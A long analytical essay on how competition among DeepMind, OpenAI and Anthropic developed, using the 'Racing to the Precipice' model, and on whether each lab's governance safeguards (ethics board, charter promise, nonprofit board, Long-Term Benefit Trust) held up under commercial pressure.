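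Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is absurdly little. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach the most dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. Under the rule Amodei wants from Congress, the six waits would total 360 to 540 days, close to the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. Anthropic has adopted only a fraction of the delay that its chief executive considers useful, presumably because its competitors have not adopted any.

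Outsiders can't easily check the postponement either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company had already disclosed in its prospectus a delay of more than a month. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and two more models on 9 November. METR's evaluators may be able to confirm the next delay, but they do not decide how long it lasts.

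Other critics object to who would be in charge. Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, fears that officials would hold too much power and that the largest labs would write the rules to keep others out.

Google, meanwhile, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei has called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security and alignment work by January.

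## Did the people involved foresee a race between labs?

By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were openly racing each other. That month OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved a famous mathematical problem. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that OpenAI began the attempt after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already succeeded. Murgia's Financial Times commentary, *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, traces the race to the split between the two companies.

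People who founded, funded or staffed the three labs had been discussing the danger of a race between labs since at least 2011.

### Legg's double-edged sword

Shane Legg raised the possibility of a race in 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old. A LessWrong member was emailing AI researchers questions about risk, including whether people were worried enough. Legg answered that awareness was too low, but that raising it could be a "double edged sword". He wrote that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "start to secretly panic", which could set off an arms race.

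He also thought that work on AI risk needed much more money, but that simply spending more probably wouldn't help much and might make things worse. He saw the main obstacle as cultural, because few researchers took seriously the idea of human-level AI within their lifetimes. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2018 and a 50% chance by 2028. He put the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction soon afterwards at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate.

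The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before trying to build AGI. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he expected any abstract analysis of its safety to be "very shaky". One reader objected that understanding AGI is different from building it, and suggested that researchers could study a range of designs, check that the range was safe, and experiment only within it. This plan would have been more cautious, but nobody in 2011 knew how to carry it out. Legg's answer gave him a reason to continue with DeepMind despite the danger he had just described.

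Legg was right that fear of AI could start a competition, but he expected companies and governments to panic in secret. Musk and Altman instead publicly announced a rival to Google and said it was for the good of humanity. The safety community had worked hard to spread fear of AI through *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference.

### Five people discuss strategy

On 27 October 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI met to argue about MIRI's strategy with Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. Karnofsky had called the meeting because the three of them kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad. Less than four years later, Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI and Karnofsky was on its board.

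Most of the 62-page transcript that MIRI (2014) published is about how hard it would be to make AI safe. Karnofsky expected better AI tools to help solve the hardest problems later. Yudkowsky replied that AI might by then be developing too fast to leave time for that. The five participants also discussed how other people would behave once AGI looked close.

Karnofsky hypothesised that recognising a technology as dangerous usually leads to serious cooperation, though he wanted someone to check this against history. He said that people had sometimes agreed not to do certain things with a dangerous technology until everyone was ready, often with governments taking control. Amodei had suggested that there would be a watershed moment when people agreed that AI was imminent and began to take safety seriously. According to MIRI's summary of the disagreements, both men thought it was relatively easy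 to get people to rally behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

Yudkowsky cited the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to get people to take nuclear chain reactions seriously. Szilard needed help from Enrico Fermi and then Albert Einstein, who wrote to President Roosevelt. Yudkowsky doubted that a president would act on such a letter today. He could imagine politicians paying $100 million for AI if the field's leaders said it would protect the country from terrorists, but he was less sure that anyone could explain friendliness to them. The example is even less encouraging than he suggested, because Szilard's campaign led to the Manhattan Project, which Altman invoked by name when he proposed OpenAI.

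The group also knew that useful work could bring AGI sooner. Amodei recalled hearing Yudkowsky say that even making science more honest might be harmful, since it could speed up AI more than it sped up safety. Yudkowsky conceded that this was hard to argue about scientific debate in particular. Muehlhauser saw a similar problem with MIRI's own research, because someone could use knowledge of how to build a friendly AI to build an unfriendly AGI. He thought this might be a reason to keep some of the work secret. OpenAI's safety staff later faced this problem when they published the scaling laws.

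Nobody in the transcript considers what would happen if people who shared these fears founded competing labs. Muehlhauser did say it was reasonable to ask how a nonprofit's team could build friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI, but the five were still imagining only one careful group, with everyone else being careless.

Karnofsky and Amodei were right that many people would rally behind safety. Thousands signed the 2015 open letter, and the heads of the leading labs signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But the cooperation Karnofsky expected to follow has been slow to develop, and the labs grew much larger in the meantime.

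### A model of racing teams

That same month, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a mathematical model of how much safety competing AI teams would give up to finish first. According to MIRI, Carl Shulman contributed to the paper while he was a research fellow there, so this warning also came from inside the safety community.

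The model uses five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ, with all values equally likely |
| µ | The highest possible capability; if it is large, skill matters much more than skipping precautions |
| s | The level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

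Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. The answer depends on what the teams know:

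- If they know nobody's capability, including their own, every team chooses s = µ / (en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (en − e + 1).
- If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team wins with s = Δ / e, where Δ is the gap between the best two teams.

Any result above 1 counts as 1, or complete safety.

The last formula is the easiest to derive. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth at most s − Δ to the second team, because that is the highest probability that its AI would work. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, the leader's chance of success multiplied by how much the second team values that success. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which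 nobody wants to overtake it.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know these figures, and each thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster. The capability gap is 0.3 and enmity (e) is 1, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 ÷ 1 = 0.3. Its score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which its rival can match only by dropping every precaution. The leader wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%.

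If a third team joins with a capability of 0.7, the gap between the top two teams shrinks to 0.1. At full enmity, the leader then cuts its safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 90%. The third team raises the risk by being close behind the leader, even though it never builds an AI.

A newcomer could also be too weak to make a difference, or strong enough to widen the gap. The table gives the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have, calculated from the formulas with µ = 1.

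| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Three teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Three teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 75% | 56% | 63% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 75% | 42% | 53% |

"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which teams can move faster by skimping on safety. More teams and more enmity between them generally raise the risk of disaster. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

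Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a particular reason to cut corners. But secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other, and the researchers recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

### What the model implies about founding another lab

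The model is discouraging for anyone who wants to found another safety-minded lab. All the teams in it fear disaster equally, but they still give up safety to avoid losing to each other, so a founder's sincere fear of AI doesn't protect anyone. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, and Amodei's group no longer trusted Altman. Both attitudes count as enmity in the model, and enmity makes things worse.

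A newcomer can still lower the risk by making the labs less hostile to each other. If everyone knows everyone's capability, going from two teams with an enmity of 1 to three teams with an enmity of 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 53%. But if the third team forms because of a quarrel that raises enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance rises from 42% to 75%. Anthropic's founding was closer to the second case.

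These percentages are illustrative and depend heavily on several assumptions, most importantly that the first AI determines the whole outcome. So far, labs have released models of similar ability within months of each other, and a lab that can catch up next year has less reason to take risks now. The model therefore fits the last stage before AGI better than the years since 2015, and it fits that stage only if the first AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage.

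Armstrong and colleagues also assume that precautions only slow a team down. *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, includes the objection that developers may need some safety to make their systems effective in the real world. Learning from human preferences, for example, made OpenAI's models both better behaved and easier to sell. The discussion also includes a suggestion to add a government regulator, which could stop all the teams from skimping on safety.

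The founders of a safety-minded lab would probably object most to the model's assumption that all teams fear disaster equally. If their rivals are careless, a win by a careful team makes disaster less likely. The model also leaves out the benefit Anthropic claims to provide, because no team in it can discover a safety method and share it with the others. These are serious limitations, but a founder who relies on them has to show that the new lab actually is more careful, not just that it intends to be, or that its methods actually spread.

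### Cooperation at OpenAI

By 2017, Amodei was trying to prevent a race. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2017) asked him how AI developers could avoid an arms race in which they neglected safety. Amodei said this was part of the reason OpenAI worked with DeepMind. He had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while, and he thought friends could settle disagreements without fear or uncertainty. He said the harder question was whether this would still work when other organisations saw how powerful AI was and joined in. "My hope is that we can," he said, adding that it would not be easy.

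In the 2013 model's terms, he was trying to keep enmity low. This was sensible while there were two such labs with friendly researchers, but it depended on a few personal relationships, and some of the most important ones broke down inside OpenAI. According to Murgia, Altman and Amodei refused to hold hands for a photograph at a summit in India in February 2026, although the other leaders did.

Wiblin also asked whether it would be good or bad for AI to arrive sooner. Amodei answered that, for safety alone, more time is always good. But he added that researchers might be able to solve some of the hardest problems only in the last couple of years before AGI, in which case delay would just postpone the rush to solve them. Wiblin compared this to a student who will write an essay the night before the deadline, whenever the deadline is. Amodei also wanted AGI to arrive in a stable political environment.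 He had once thought this was a reason to build it soon, but after a year of political instability he was no longer sure.

He didn't think the decision was his in any case. He said the pace of AI was "not a variable that I have a lot of control over" because it depended on the whole field, though he guessed that his own work might speed up progress a little. That was a fair description at the time, since OpenAI had only about 55 employees. It was much less accurate by 2020, after he had led the development of GPT-3.

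In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. According to a passage Alexander quotes from the 2026 New Yorker investigation, Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. He suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of AI labs, which would eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman did not understand how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

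Brockman then reportedly proposed nearly the opposite. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* summarises the New Yorker's account of a "countries plan", in which OpenAI would play world powers, including China and Russia, against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma that made it "kind of dangerous" for a country not to fund OpenAI. The New Yorker, which says it reviewed documents from the time, reports that the plan was popular with executives, who abandoned it only after employees talked of quitting.

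OpenAI calls this description ridiculous and says that people at most discussed, in general terms, how to encourage cooperation between nations. Clark now works for a competitor, and Hedley was recalling a meeting from years before, so their accounts should be treated with some caution. But the documents suggest that the plan was more than a passing joke. If the New Yorker is right, OpenAI's executives heard a proposal for preventing a race but were more interested in a plan to profit from one.

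People at OpenAI gave some thought to the danger of a race. Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race, and OpenAI's charter later included a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project that was close to AGI. Three of its policy staff also discussed arms races between labs and the ways OpenAI could make things worse in *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an 80,000 Hours interview after the release of GPT-2.

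### Why they went ahead

The people involved foresaw the general danger but not the form it took. By the end of 2013, members of the safety community had written that fear of AI could start an arms race, that safety research could help people build unsafe AI, and that extra teams usually make a race more dangerous. Scott Alexander described such a race in an essay on openness within a week of OpenAI's launch, and OpenAI's founders discussed his argument. But no one predicted in these warnings that the community itself would produce the competitors, as one group after another left to found a lab it trusted more. In 2017 Amodei, who later left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, told Wiblin that he wanted to stay at OpenAI until someone built AGI.

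Those who saw the danger went ahead mainly because they thought somebody would build AGI anyway. The argument that one more careful competitor seems to add little risk to a race that is coming anyway is weakest when there are few competitors. In the model, with µ and e both at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, adding a third team to two raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, while adding an eleventh to ten raises it only from 90% to 91%. DeepMind had few serious rivals in trying to build AGI in 2015, so OpenAI's founders had a weaker excuse than anyone starting a lab now.

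Some of them also thought part of the safety work might have to wait. In 2011 Legg believed that researchers could usefully address some theoretical issues, but not much more, until they had a concrete understanding of AGI. In 2017 Amodei wanted to start on safety immediately, but he thought some of the hardest problems might stay out of reach until shortly before AGI. This belief made losing the early years seem less serious. They may have been right about research, but labs and governments can negotiate before researchers know how to align AGI, and an agreement is easier to reach while fewer companies have money at stake.

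Several of the people involved knew that founding another lab was risky. They could not have known how large the risk was, or how much money ChatGPT would bring into the field. Their worst failure was to rely on cooperation without making any firm arrangement for it while the labs were still small. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies agree on safety standards and that governments then seek an international agreement. His proposal resembles the plan Hedley had presented to OpenAI's executives nine years earlier.

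## Did the safeguards written into the three labs hold?

The founders made firmer arrangements inside their own companies than they made with each other. DeepMind's founders sold to Google on the understanding that an ethics board would oversee AGI. OpenAI's founders put a nonprofit in charge and promised to stop competing if a careful rival got close to AGI first. Anthropic's founders gave outsiders with no financial stake the power to choose most of its directors. Much of the case for founding a careful lab depended on these safeguards, because a founder's caution protects nobody if an owner can overrule it, or if the founder has a change of mind and nobody can intervene.

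### DeepMind's ethics board

Jaan Tallinn, who held about 1% of DeepMind, said in an article on the Oxford Martin School's website that the company chose Google partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board. As far as he knew, Google's offer was not the highest, though he said he had not been privy to the negotiations.

*DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's investigation for the magazine 1843, gives the fullest account of the promise. The two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract drafted by senior London barristers. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created. One source told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing against Google, and another said that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. Most of his sources were anonymous, and neither company has published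 the contract.

Even on this description, the board had little to do for years. Its power covered AGI, which did not exist, and someone would first have to decide that a system counted as AGI. Outsiders could not check on the board because DeepMind refused to name its members.

The only known meeting of DeepMind's ethics board took place in 2015 at SpaceX. Musk hosted it, and before the end of the year he and Altman announced a rival lab, OpenAI. In January 2016 a Guardian journalist asked Demis Hassabis whether he would make any information about the board public. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he answered, according to *deep mind* (2018), a blog's copy of the newspaper's report. But Andreas Kirsch, who works at DeepMind, lists one informal meeting in 2015, after which the company "effectively abandoned" the board, in a timeline quoted in the 2026 LessWrong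 post *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*.

DeepMind's health division had a more open arrangement. Mustafa Suleyman set up a panel of well-known people from British medicine and technology to review its work with hospitals. The panel first met in June 2016 and planned to meet four times a year and publish its findings. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was window-dressing, and that Suleyman scoffed when asked to give panel members the powers of non-executive directors. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended it as more radical than Bracken expected, since members could speak freely.

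Members of DeepMind Health's independent review panel could criticise DeepMind but had no vote on who owned the division. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing DeepMind Health into its own health business, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice. Suleyman had written two years earlier that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent and that Google could not use the data for other products.

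### Project Mario

DeepMind's founders also sought a stronger safeguard than the ethics board through a long negotiation for independence, which Mallaby calls Project Mario in *The Infinity Machine* (2026). One of their ideas was a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had ended, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Hassabis had told staff on a video call in April that the effort was over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

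The founders had bargained from a weak position. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 and charged other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, so it could not have left without finding another very rich backer. Its main leverage was its researchers' loyalty to Hassabis, because Google would have gained little from owning the company if they had followed him elsewhere. But Hassabis wanted to build AGI, and Google had the computers he needed. Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash before the sale and a plan to pay for research by designing games. If so, the founders relied on a promise when they sold in 2014, even though their bargaining position was strongest then.

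Hassabis concluded, in words Kirsch quotes, that he should put the energy he had spent on a "trustless negotiation" into "creating real trust". This approach has earned him a lot of influence. In April 2023, when Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and put him in charge of the combined group. He now runs far more of Google's AI work than he did as head of a semi-independent lab in London, though Google can remove him whenever it wants.

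A military contract tested the new approach in 2026. Google had excluded weapons and surveillance from its AI principles in 2018, then dropped those exclusions in 2025 in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. More than 600 employees signed an open letter asking the company not to give the Pentagon blanket permission to use its models for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, proposed a review body and wrote directly to Hassabis, who referred him to two policy staff members. Google signed the contract, and Turner resigned. The LessWrong post argues that Hassabis sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like this would happen. Hassabis maintains that the company's principles have not changed, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 post he co-wrote.

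Whether or not one supports the contract, the 2014 safeguards played no part in the decision. The founders had expected to need them for AGI, but had already lost them over a much more ordinary question.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left. In it, OpenAI said it worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI expected to do this once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

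This promise was the most direct answer anyone had given to the enmity that *Racing to the Precipice* describes, since a team that would happily help the winner has no reason to skip tests. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and a company losing a race has strong reasons to find fault with the leader. It would also have to estimate the chances of a competitor whose research it could not see. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be on the cutting edge of capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough. It therefore planned to lead, and promised to give way only if that plan failed.

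OpenAI still cited the promise as a safeguard five years later. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, mentioned the Charter alongside the cap on its investors' returns, which was at first 100 times their investment. OpenAI argued that without such a cap it might be tempted to release something catastrophically dangerous in pursuit of unlimited profit.

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise. It left the promise out of a new set of principles in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026), although the 2018 text is still on its website. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* also noted the new principles' strong emphasis on economic benefits. Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology so that no one has the ring. This is a coherent reason to drop the promise, since helping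 a rival build AGI would give the rival that power. But Altman had preferred many AIs to a few since 2015, and OpenAI had still kept the promise in its Charter. By 2026 the most obvious candidate for OpenAI's help was Anthropic, whose founders no longer trusted Altman.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's strongest safeguard was its nonprofit board, which the founders left in control of the for-profit arm they created in 2019. The directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, and under the Charter their main duty was to humanity.

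Three directors left in 2023 and nobody replaced them, so by November six people held this power: Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders. Two of the outsiders had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, had worked for Open Philanthropy. She joined the board in 2021, the year Holden Karnofsky, the board's previous link to that donor, stepped down. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, was on the board of a leading effective altruism charity. The third outsider, Adam D'Angelo, ran the question-and-answer website Quora and had no such ties.

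On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman. Their only public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he deeply regretted his part in the firing. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

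OpenAI's board lost because the company's employees could leave together and take their knowledge with them, though nobody showed that the board had exceeded its powers. When executives warned that the company would collapse, Toner reportedly replied that letting this happen could be consistent with the mission. The Charter did allow it. But Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's researchers, so a collapse would only have moved them to a company with no nonprofit board, without making anyone safer.

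The employees had mixed reasons. Many admired Altman, and the board had given them almost no explanation for firing him. They were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart.

The evidence fits a loss of trust in Altman better than an effective altruist plot to slow AI down. Sutskever had supplied a long memo about Altman's conduct, and D'Angelo voted with Toner and McCauley to fire him. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had misled the directors about safety procedures, had not told them that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had let them learn about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board, found that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from worries about product safety or the pace of development.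 OpenAI published only a summary of this review, and its new directors had an interest in closing the matter, but the finding broadly agrees with what the old directors said.

Still, the two directors' background probably influenced how they acted on their distrust. They took seriously the idea that OpenAI might have to sacrifice itself, and over that weekend the board discussed a merger with Anthropic. Anthropic's leaders, who had left OpenAI three years earlier, would have run the combined company. Sutskever later testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, and the merger didn't happen. It was the closest OpenAI ever came to doing what the Charter described.

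### The safety staff leave

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work on controlling superintelligent machines. Sutskever and Jan Leike, one of the inventors of learning from human preferences, led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never got the share it was promised. Miles Brundage, who had reviewed *Superintelligence* nine years before, left in October. OpenAI also disbanded his team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI.

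Only OpenAI's managers could see how they divided the company's chips, so nobody else could check whether they kept the promise of computing power, though such a promise looks much easier to verify than a promise to be careful. Those with the most reason to complain could do little except resign. Leike went to Anthropic, and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman followed that August. Each departure strengthened a rival that OpenAI's safety staff trusted more, and left fewer people inside OpenAI to object in future.

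Daniel Kokotajlo's departure did force a change. Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left that spring, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on these agreements in May, OpenAI released former employees from them and said it would not take anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo succeeded because the arrangement embarrassed OpenAI as soon as the public heard of it, and because OpenAI lost very little by giving it up.

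### What the OpenAI Foundation kept

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to raise far more money than its structure allowed. That December it proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business in exchange for shares. Former employees, charities and academics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop this. The attorneys general had that power because the nonprofit was a charity, and charities cannot simply give away their assets. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed a revised plan on 28 October.

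OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. The directors must consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security.

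OpenAI removed the limit on investors' returns. Two years earlier it had defended the limit as protection against its own greed, so this was a real loss, and the foundation's stake in the company only partly makes up for it. The foundation now gains whenever the share price rises, which gives it more money for charitable work but also a reason to dislike delays. Most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so if the foundation overruled the company, many of them would in practice be overruling decisions they had helped make.

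OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that this happened when the company restructured. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026), which compares the company's annual tax filings, places the cut in the filing for 2024, before the restructuring was complete. The shorter statement doesn't remove any of the foundation's powers, but directors who must consider only the mission now have less text to rely on.

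### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders had watched OpenAI's arrangements from the inside, and in 2023 they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to separate the power to choose directors from any interest in profit. The trust has five members, with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and is meant to keep them from having any financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They hold a special stock, Class T, whose only important use is to elect directors. They would choose one of the five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

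Anthropic's founders allowed large enough majorities of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company justified this by calling the design an experiment. That is sensible for something untried, but the trustees had to know that a serious conflict with investors could end with them losing their powers.

The first trustees included Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson, who was running an effective altruism charity. More recent ones have come from foreign policy and national security. In January 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs, joined the trust. In Anthropic's announcement, the trust's chair welcomed his understanding of AI's growing place in competition between nations.

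The trustees were slow to use their main power, choosing directors. They chose their first, Jay Kreps, the head of a data company, in May 2024. Luke Muehlhauser, the former director of MIRI, left the board at about the same time. A year later they chose Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Kreps and Hastings are experienced and independent, and may well stand up to a chief executive, but neither had worked on AI safety. There is no public record of the trustees or their directors blocking or objecting to a decision by Anthropic's management. Outsiders cannot tell whether they had no reason to object or objected in private.

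### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic sent regulators a draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026 and sold shares to the public in November. It raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The trust kept its role, but the seven founders now jointly control a share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. This is safer than the sole control Musk had wanted at OpenAI because the founders have to agree among themselves, but they are still hard to remove.

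On paper, the trust elects four of the seven directors. The fourth seat has a condition attached, as Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains:

- The trust chooses three directors on its own.
- The other shareholders choose three, and the founders have a majority of those votes.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

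If the board split three against three over whether to delay a model, the seventh director would decide. So the trustees have a majority only while someone acceptable to the founders agrees with them. Anthropic used an exemption from the usual independence rules to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI* (2026). As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* points out, the trust also can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly and has to work through the directors it elects.

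The arrangement protects the company from outside shareholders. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, compares it with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors could hardly refuse such a high offer, whatever they thought of Musk, but Anthropic can take other considerations into account because it is a public benefit corporation. So a fund that wants faster releases cannot vote the founders out, and the founders can sacrifice profit if they want to. The structure gives much less protection against the founders themselves.

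The founders also face financial pressure that no voting rule can remove. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion, and the company made an operating loss that quarter. Revenue is growing very fast, so the company may pay these bills easily, but only if it keeps releasing models that people want to buy. On the day trading began, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The trustees may have to decide whether he has kept that promise.

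### Money, employees and rivals

| Safeguard | Who could use it | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | Members whose names are secret | Google's growing control, 2015 to 2021 | One known meeting; senior Google executives took over the review |
| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | OpenAI itself | Never publicly invoked | Absent from the 2026 principles |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Its directors | Removal of Altman, November 2023 | He returned after five days; three of the four who removed him lost their seats |
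| OpenAI's charitable status | Two attorneys general | Plan to end nonprofit control, 2024 to 2025 | The nonprofit kept control, but the limit on returns went |
| Anthropic's trust | Five trustees | No public conflict yet | It has chosen directors; the founders can block one of its four |

Each lab needed more money than people worried about AI could supply, and the companies that had the money had other priorities. Google could keep funding DeepMind while the founders asked for a better arrangement, so it did not have to break the lab's ethics agreement in court. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023, but its offer to hire OpenAI's staff had more influence than any board vote.

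Employees had a great deal of power at OpenAI and very little at Google, mainly because far more of them were willing to quit at OpenAI. Nearly everyone there threatened to leave at once for a job that was already waiting. At Google, hundreds signed a letter, but only Turner had resigned over the contract when the LessWrong post appeared. Researchers who are hard to replace could in principle stop a lab from releasing a dangerous model. So far, they have acted together on that scale only once, to reinstate OpenAI's chief executive.

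Competition also weakened the safeguards. Each one gives someone the power to slow one lab down, but that person will hesitate to use it if another lab would move ahead. The founding of OpenAI and then Anthropic made slowing down harder for everyone, including the directors and trustees whom the founders had appointed to be careful.

The attorneys general changed OpenAI's plan because they didn't depend on the company. They owned no shares and didn't need its researchers' goodwill, and the law gave them grounds to act that OpenAI could not change. DeepMind's founders had only a secret contract, which no outsider could ask a court to enforce. Anthropic has never been a charity, so officials do not have the same power over it. It is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law lets only shareholders sue if the directors of such a company fail to balance profit against its public purpose.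 In a listed company, a group with $2 million of stock can bring such a case, so going public has greatly increased the number of people who could sue Anthropic over its mission.

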